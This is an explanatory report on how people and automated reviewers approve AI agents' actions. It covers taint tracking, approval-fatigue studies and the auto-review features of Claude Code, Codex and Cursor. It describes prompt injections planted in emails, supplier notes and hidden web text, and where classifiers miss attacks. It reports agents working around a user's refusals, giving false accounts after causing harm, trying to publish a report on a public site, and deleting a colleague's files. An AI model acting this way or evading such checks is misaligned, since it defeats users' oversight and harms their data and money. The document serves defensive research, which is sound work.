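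A project can limit what the agent can access instead of limiting what it reads. A setting in GitHub's workflows restricts an agent to public repositories. An agent with this setting could read bug reports from any stranger, because it would have no private code to leak. A second agent could work on the private code and read only approved contributions. An attacker might still make the first agent post a foolish comment, but the maintainers can delete it.

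### Old memories and fresh sessions

Restarting the assistant is an easy way to clear taint from its context, but it doesn't clear the assistant's saved memory. Suppose a forged email in October leads the assistant to save the note "The printer's new account ends in 4417." In November the owner starts a new session and types "Pay the printer." The assistant has read no mail that day, but it takes the account number from its own notes.

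If the software saved the note without a label, the gate will treat the number as trusted. If it kept the label, the session becomes tainted when the assistant loads the note, and the gate holds the payment. The same applies to drafts, calendar entries and files that the assistant wrote while it was exposed. An approval request should also show where the note came from, such as "saved on October 12 after reading an email from this address," since the owner is unlikely to remember.

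A restart removes taint only if the new session's task also comes from a trusted source, which means that the owner types it or that ordinary software starts a task the owner scheduled earlier. If the harness instead compacts an exposed agent's context, an attacker's instruction may end up in the shorter version, so the harness should keep that version labeled as untrusted.

A fresh session therefore helps with work that doesn't depend on the mail, such as paying the rent, but not with paying the invoices that arrived this morning, because the new session would have to read them again.

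### Endorsing a text once

For work that does depend on untrusted text, the owner can endorse the text. In the earlier to-do email example, one endorsement replaced ten approvals because the software relabels the email as trusted, which lets the agent read it without tainting its context.

Prudentia, the agent from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, decides when to ask the user to endorse a hidden text. It has access to its context's trust label and the policy on each tool. Before opening a hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make next. If any of those calls would need a trusted context, it can ask the user to endorse the text first. Otherwise it opens the text, and its context becomes untrusted. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. Prudentia opened both texts without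 asking because it only had to report what they contained.

Prudentia has no equivalent for secrets, such as permission to treat a private document as public from then on. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether someone may share private information usually depends on the situation, so they prefer approval of each message.

They measure an agent's independence in two ways. Let *v*(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and therefore need a person's approval, counting requests for endorsement as well. For a set of *n* tasks,

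- **HITL load** (for "human in the loop") is the sum of *v*(τ) over all tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@*k*** (for "task completion rate") is the share of the *n* tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking a human. The table gives the HITL load on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five repetitions, with TCR@0 in parentheses.

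| Model | Ask before every consequential call | Labels only | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (28.0%) | 39.4 (38.4%) | 7.8 (50.3%) | 23.8 (42.5%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (24.3%) | 32.4 (35.5%) | 18.8 (50.1%) | 16.4 (59.1%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (32.8%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 19.2 (59.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (35.1%) | 40.4 (43.4%) | 41.3 (57.1%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

Labels alone removed between a fifth and a third of the requests without changing the number of completed tasks. With GPT-5, the most capable of the four models, Prudentia made about one request for every 11 tasks it completed. It finished 79.5% of tasks with at most one request and 80.0% with no limit, so allowing more than one hardly helped.

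GPT-4o is the exception. With that model, Prudentia made three times as many requests as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without asking. Part of the difference in requests arises because HITL load counts only completed tasks, which lowers the count for FIDES. It completed 56.3% of tasks with GPT-4o, while Prudentia completed 61.4%. But that gap is too small to account for most of the difference.

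Prudentia also costs more to run than labels alone, at about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o versus about 0.4 to 1.1 cents. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce this cost. For most firms, a few cents is less than the cost of interrupting someone.

On WASP, the benchmark for web agents, the user asks only for a comment or an upvote on GitLab or Reddit. An agent that had to ask before every consequential click or keystroke averaged 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task, depending on the model and site. Planted instructions diverted it from the task in 15% to 61% of tests. No attack diverted Prudentia. It needed no approvals on WASP and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. These tasks are easy to protect, however, because they never depend on the content of a stranger's post.

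No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted the requests in runs without attacks and assumed that a user would approve them, that a user would refuse any call that came from an attack, and that every label was correct. The results are therefore good evidence of how often such an agent would ask, but they don't show how many attacks a real person would let through.

### When an endorsement is wrong

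A mistaken approval lets one harmful call through, while a mistaken endorsement can let through every call that the text contains instructions for. Suppose an attacker adds three fraudulent payments to the to-do email. The owner has a 90% chance of catching fraud when reading the email or when reviewing a single payment, and the decisions are independent.

| | Approve each payment | Endorse the email |
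|---|---|---|
| At least one fraudulent payment goes through | 27.1% | 10% |
| All three go through | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average number that go through | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Endorsement fails less often in this example, because the owner has only one chance to make a mistake. But when it fails, the firm loses all three payments. A firm that could survive one fraudulent payment but not three should prefer separate approvals.

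The equal catch rates favor endorsement, because a payment request shows the owner an account number and an amount, while an email can bury both in a long paragraph. The owner may not even see the instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of injections on the web were invisible to people, for instance because the text was tiny, had the same color as the background or sat in a part of the page that browsers don't display. If the owner endorses the email as it appears on screen but the model reads the raw version, the owner also endorses any hidden text.

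The harness should therefore extract the plain text, remove invisible characters, and show the owner and the model exactly the same result. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of requests for approval to future work, but suggest showing the labels and where the data came from. In their system, fixed rules trigger the requests, so an attacker can't prevent the agent from asking but might influence what the person sees.

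An endorsement can also cover only some kinds of action. The owner could endorse the to-do email for calendar entries and file changes but not for payments. If that endorsement was a mistake, the owner might have to tidy up some entries and files, but any payment would still need its own approval. Alternatively, the assistant could read the email without endorsement and show all its proposed calls on one screen. The owner would still make only one decision, but would see any call an attacker had added.

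### When the tracker misses an input

All these rules depend on software that detects untrusted text. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a tracker that sometimes misses it. As before, their gate lowers its severity threshold to 3 in a session marked as tainted. Again with a compromised model, they reduced the share of attacks in which the tracker marks the session, from 100% to zero.

The table covers the strict fixed policy described earlier and a weaker one that checks only the arguments of each call. Severe actions are again those rated 8 or higher, such as running a system command.

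| Attacks in which the tracker marks the session | Strict policy, always ask from 8: average harm | Weaker policy, always ask from 8: runs with a severe action | Weaker policy, always ask from 10: runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.34 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 0% | 0.69 | 1.7% | 7.7% |

With the strict policy in place, the harm rose only to 0.69 out of 10, the same as with no human review. The policy still blocked every severe action, so the firm lost only the benefit of the tracker.

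The weaker policy let some severe calls through to the gate, so the gate's threshold mattered. When the tracker works, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 reduces requests without increasing the number of severe actions. Behind the strict policy, it cut requests per ordinary task from 0.56 to 0.38. But with a threshold of 10, the gate reviews a system command only if the tracker has marked the session. When the tracker failed completely, severe actions got through in 7.7% of runs at a threshold of 10, compared with 1.7% at 8.

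The simulated tracker fails at random, but an attacker can look for a place where a real tracker always fails, such as a tool that a developer forgot to label. A tracker that works in 95% of sessions may then catch none of that attacker's attempts, so the bottom row is the relevant one. For the most damaging actions, the gate should request human approval whether or not the session appears tainted. In this simulation, that adds about one request for every five or six ordinary tasks.

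## How well people review what agents ask to do

Asking a person about the most damaging actions helps only if that person can tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. The simulated reviewers described so far start with catch rates of 90% (Aljumaily and colleagues) and 100% (Turan). Researchers who tested real people in 2026 found much lower rates.

### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval can reliably stop a harmful action only if it meets four conditions:

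1. The reviewer sees the exact action, including the arguments that will run.
2. The reviewer knows what the action will do.
3. The reviewer has time to think about it.
4. The reviewer can refuse, and the refusal holds.

A product can appear to meet these conditions when it doesn't. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Amazon follow a similar routine in which they pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. A reviewer can complete this routine by clicking "approve" without reading anything.

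Reviewers may also see the exact action without knowing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a working program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the project's components, the command can also change the user's settings and read their SSH key, which may give access to other computers. The approval request shows the full command but neither of these effects.

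Deadlines leave people less time to review what agents do. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), had three hours to deliver some work and described reading nothing the agent wrote. Another refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent only from reading a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

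The agent also has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

An attacker may influence the text a reviewer sees. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people, and only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. The text reviewers see should therefore come from a trusted recorder outside the agent.

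### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

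The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The overall rate was close to the 10% assumed earlier for an owner who only glances at the printer's invoice. At 10%, the threshold formula favored not asking at all.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, using the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own databases might read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Anthropic gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't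 report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex, but we can't tell this from the approval rate alone. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. Researchers can learn more by inserting a command they know is dangerous and checking whether people reject it.

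The settings people choose are better evidence that they want fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command, and another 43% who allow programs such as Python, which let an agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. These users see few requests or none, so the catch rate hardly matters for them.

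### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but it may partly reflect which testers were still taking part. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 requests more often than careful ones.

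Following the same people over time avoids this problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth.

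The agents' code may simply have improved, since all four main agents were updated during the study. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely because the reviewers who approved more also commented less, but better code would also attract fewer comments. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' submissions and 37.8% of human programmers'. By June, they approved the agents' submissions about ten percentage points more often than the humans'. A general rise in leniency therefore can't explain the change, but better code still could.

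*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports a steady rise in approval of AI-written code. It found no matching decline in the language of reviewers' comments, which would have been the expected sign that they were paying less attention.

Fatigue doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little at the start, even if it explains the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Turan's simulated reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions when completely exhausted, which is more than these testers caught when fresh. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving requests without checking them in earlier work. Still, sending people fewer requests may not be enough if they can't understand the ones they get or don't expect any to be dangerous.

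Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that learn permissions from repeated clicks on "allow", because those clicks may reflect only habit or a deadline. A tool that learned this way from Anthropic's testers would have recorded 910 approvals of a dangerous command as preferences.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Users can avoid some requests by making decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went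 beyond what the user had asked for. The simulation involved no attacker and no real money or data.

Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others worked with an AI model that allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions, including all the overreach, to the participant. The rest began by setting their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

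| | Approved every action | AI model filtered the requests | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between them and the people with the AI filter was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

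The rules did little because most put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

The choices about private information are the hardest to defend. Every action of this kind in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't know when they wrote the rule that all these actions would be overreach, and a person who might later want help with a bank statement has a reason not to choose "never". But participants often changed their minds when the assistant asked. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, but had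 then written a rule that led it to ask. Participants approved 24 of those actions.

People who wrote rules also approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other participants. A selection effect could explain part of this, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see the request and couldn't refuse it. But the share of overreach actions blocked includes those automatic refusals, and it was still lowest for this group. Having written a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study can't test this, because the groups differed in several ways at once. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

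Approving overreach can be reasonable. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Turan also found disagreement when three AI personas judged 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious persona rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. The 40.3% approval rate in the table is therefore not an error rate. Approving Anthropic's dangerous command is much more clearly an error.

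Yan recruited some of the rule-writing participants later, without random assignment. The result was similar in the original random sample, although only 16 people in that sample had written rules. A single day with 18 actions is also weak evidence about a year of use, when good rules would have more time to help.

### When a harmless-looking last step is the harmful one

Each of Yan's requests contained enough information to show what the assistant would do. Sometimes the evidence lies in earlier steps, as in an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The task then goes wrong as follows:

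1. The agent reads a note from a supplier, in which an attacker has planted instructions.
2. Following them, it copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. It asks the user for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The file contains what the user said not to send, but a reviewer can learn this only from the record of the second step. A reviewer who checks every detail of the request itself will find nothing wrong, because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

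Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people review agents' requests. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four screen designs. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first design showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence.

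| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the simplest screen to the ledger. Adding information accounted for 22.5 points of the drop, and organizing that information accounted for the other 8.3. The ledger may have been no better than the log, because the adjusted 95% interval for the effect of organization runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

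The ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact action, artifact and recipient from a trusted record. It then describes the combined effect in one plain sentence, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and links this to the steps that support it. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction. When violations depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the ledger, the same as with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

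More information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. The false refusal rate rose from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the ledger. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. At these rates, people using the ledger would stop about 1.5 more harmful requests than people using the short description, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for large payments, but not for calendar entries. False refusals might be less common in practice, because participants saw harmful requests half the time and so had reason to be suspicious.

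The ledger can also mislead a reviewer if its record is incomplete. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, the software behind it detected 69 of 80 violations that were visible only from earlier steps, but only 51 when some events were missing from the record. A polished display could make this problem worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of an agent's work increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. Its prominent green checkmarks may have contributed when they confirmed something false.

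### Why the catch rates differ

People refused far more of the bad requests in Yan's and Hossain and colleagues' studies than in Anthropic's.

| Study and design | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary requests | 1 per session, often among dozens | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
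| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

One likely reason is that people stop looking for something they rarely see. Yan's results give this only limited support. Seven of the ten requests that reached people with the AI filter were overreach, yet these people refused a slightly smaller share of the overreach than people who reviewed all 18 actions.

Reviewing was also the main task in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, while Anthropic's testers were doing coding work that the requests interrupted. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of computer commands. The owner of a small firm has other work to do, like Anthropic's testers, and no technical background, like Yan's participants. None of the three studies measured how well such an owner would handle one forged invoice a year, and the higher figures are probably too optimistic for that case.

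### Approving the plan or the step

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists step confirmation, in which the agent stops for the user's approval when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or out of scope. It also lists plan approval, in which the agent asks earlier and about the whole task. Claude Code's Plan Mode works this way.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. They are evidently engaging with the plans, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show how well they catch dangerous ones. Users may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

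A plan may also lack details, such as the account numbers in invoices the agent hasn't opened yet. Step approval shows these details but may not show how the agent arrived at them. In the auditor example, a user could approve both "send the auditor the summary totals" and "send `report.csv` to the auditor", and the agent would still send the full invoice rows.

The harness therefore has to check the file's contents against the plan's restriction or show both to the reviewer. A sensible approach is to have people approve the scope of a task once, then ask them again about any irreversible step for which the plan lacked important details, such as an account number.

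People seem to prefer checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, when an early mistake may mean starting over. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that found this preference among 48 participants. The experiment doesn't show how many harmful actions people would catch.

### What people do in everyday use

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (answers could overlap). About a third said they had become less careful over time (33.6%). One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

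The respondents are volunteers describing their own behavior, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. The survey is more useful for showing what gets their attention. About three quarters (76.6%) say they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. Requiring approval mainly for consequential actions would therefore match what many people already try to check. But if a prompt injection produced an ordinary-looking request, such as sending a report to the auditor, it would not make them suspicious.

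Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible and found some human involvement in 73%. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, and involvement doesn't mean that anyone approved the call. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the irreversible share would probably be larger for an assistant that sends email and pays invoices.

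Even so, if 0.8% of calls are irreversible, reviewing only those could save a lot of time. For an agent that makes 1,000 calls in a day, reviewing every call would take about four and a half hours at 16.3 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen. Reviewing only the eight irreversible calls would take less than five minutes, even with the slower ledger.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is a stretch in which the agent works without stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

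That interpretation is plausible for code, which a programmer can test and change before releasing it. But people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean that people are stopping more harmful actions. Watching an agent is also a weak safeguard against irreversible actions, because a payment may go through before anyone can stop it.

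Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them the agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the agent's approval request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

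Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of what happened. But public reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely write about requests they handled well, and victims of a leak may never learn of it.

Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's changes to files instead of each command. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands on files but holds all the changes in a temporary area. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. They can do this once for the whole session. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks before a program opens a sensitive file.

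On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as usual while asking less of their users. In another 11 tasks, a command had hidden destructive effects, which the agents noticed and reversed in eight cases. In the other three, the effects looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have had to spot them in the final list of changes.

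## Automated reviewers in place of a person

During 2026, the makers of popular coding agents began to send approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person. The change started in March, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. The AI code editor Cursor also has a feature called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In Codex, a person was still the default reviewer as of May.

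The companies use automated reviewers mainly because people who get too many approval requests stop reading them or turn them off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. For these users, an automated reviewer would check commands that nobody was reviewing.

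### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The agent opens a file that a stranger contributed to the project, and then proposes a shell command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation, the two calls go through these steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Opening the file needs no review, and neither would editing it, because the project's version history can restore the old text. If the user has written a "deny" rule for a call, the call never runs. An "ask" rule always sends it to a person.
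2. A scanner checks the file's contents before the agent reads them. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the scanner adds a warning to the agent's context, but the agent still reads the text.
3. No fixed rule covers the shell command, so it goes to a classifier, a separate model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the command, it considers it again with more careful reasoning.
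4. Some categories never pass. The classifier blocks a command that sends secrets to an outside address even if the user requested it. Other dangerous commands pass if the user asked for exactly that action. "Force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not.
5. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no person is present, it ends the session.

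In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, where an attacker's text would be. This protects the classifier from most prompt injections but also hides evidence from it. A classifier built this way for the inbox assistant would see the owner's request to "pay what's due" and a payment of $2,300 to some account, but not that the account number came from this morning's email.

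Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. The classifier now checks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that discards changes, and checks whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. Both checks help it determine whether someone could undo the action. Auto mode still doesn't track whether the agent has read untrusted input, so it belongs with the frameworks that base the decision on the action. Its scanner is a detector, and a well-written attack may get past it.

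### Codex and Cursor

Codex runs commands without review if they stay inside its sandbox. If the agent asks to reach the network, edit files outside the sandbox or use a tool that requires approval, a second Codex agent reviews the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

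Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides whether to block an action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) gives the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. The reviewer is more lenient when less is at stake. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

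| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, calls that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox permits | Commands that an allowlist or the sandbox covers |
| What the automated reviewer can read | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's messages and the results of its calls | The action in context, and files it chooses to open |
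| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Not stated |

The two reviewers that read more have better evidence, but an attacker may have written some of it.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, a drop that Trębacz and colleagues attribute mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse. They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions users would allow. But users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is little evidence of safety. Gomes and McPeak published no catch rate for Cursor.

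### How much auto mode catches

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through requests therefore adds almost nothing to auto mode, though a careful person might add much more.

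Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so if they follow this advice, their manual sessions will involve riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

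In a third test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

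Earlier results were worse. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

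In the March results, the quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and refused 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage lowered the false refusal rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff for coding, where most calls are harmless and a refusal interrupts work.

The right choice depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the same rates applied to the printer's invoice, one payment in 200 was fraudulent, a fifth of any stolen money was recovered, and a wrongly refused payment cost $100. Using both stages would cost the firm about $2 per payment, compared with $9 for the first stage alone. For a $60,000 payment, a fraud would cost the firm $48,000 after recovery, so both stages would cost about $41 and the first stage alone $24. A firm could reasonably use a stricter reviewer for its largest payments.

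### The prompt injection test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The test used the versions available on July 17, 2026.

| Model | With an automated reviewer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
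| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, which left the automated reviewer little to improve, so the result is mostly evidence about the models. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is larger, but Codex's Auto-review mode also restores the sandbox that Full Access mode removes, so the test can't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's.

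The test used a fixed set of attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Nobody revised them to get past the models or reviewers being tested. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser tools. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were repetitions of 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model being vulnerable to about 4% of possible attacks. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by his account, got past auto mode 80% of the time.

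### Limits the user never stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the newest independent test, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with no attackers involved. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the automated reviewer approves.

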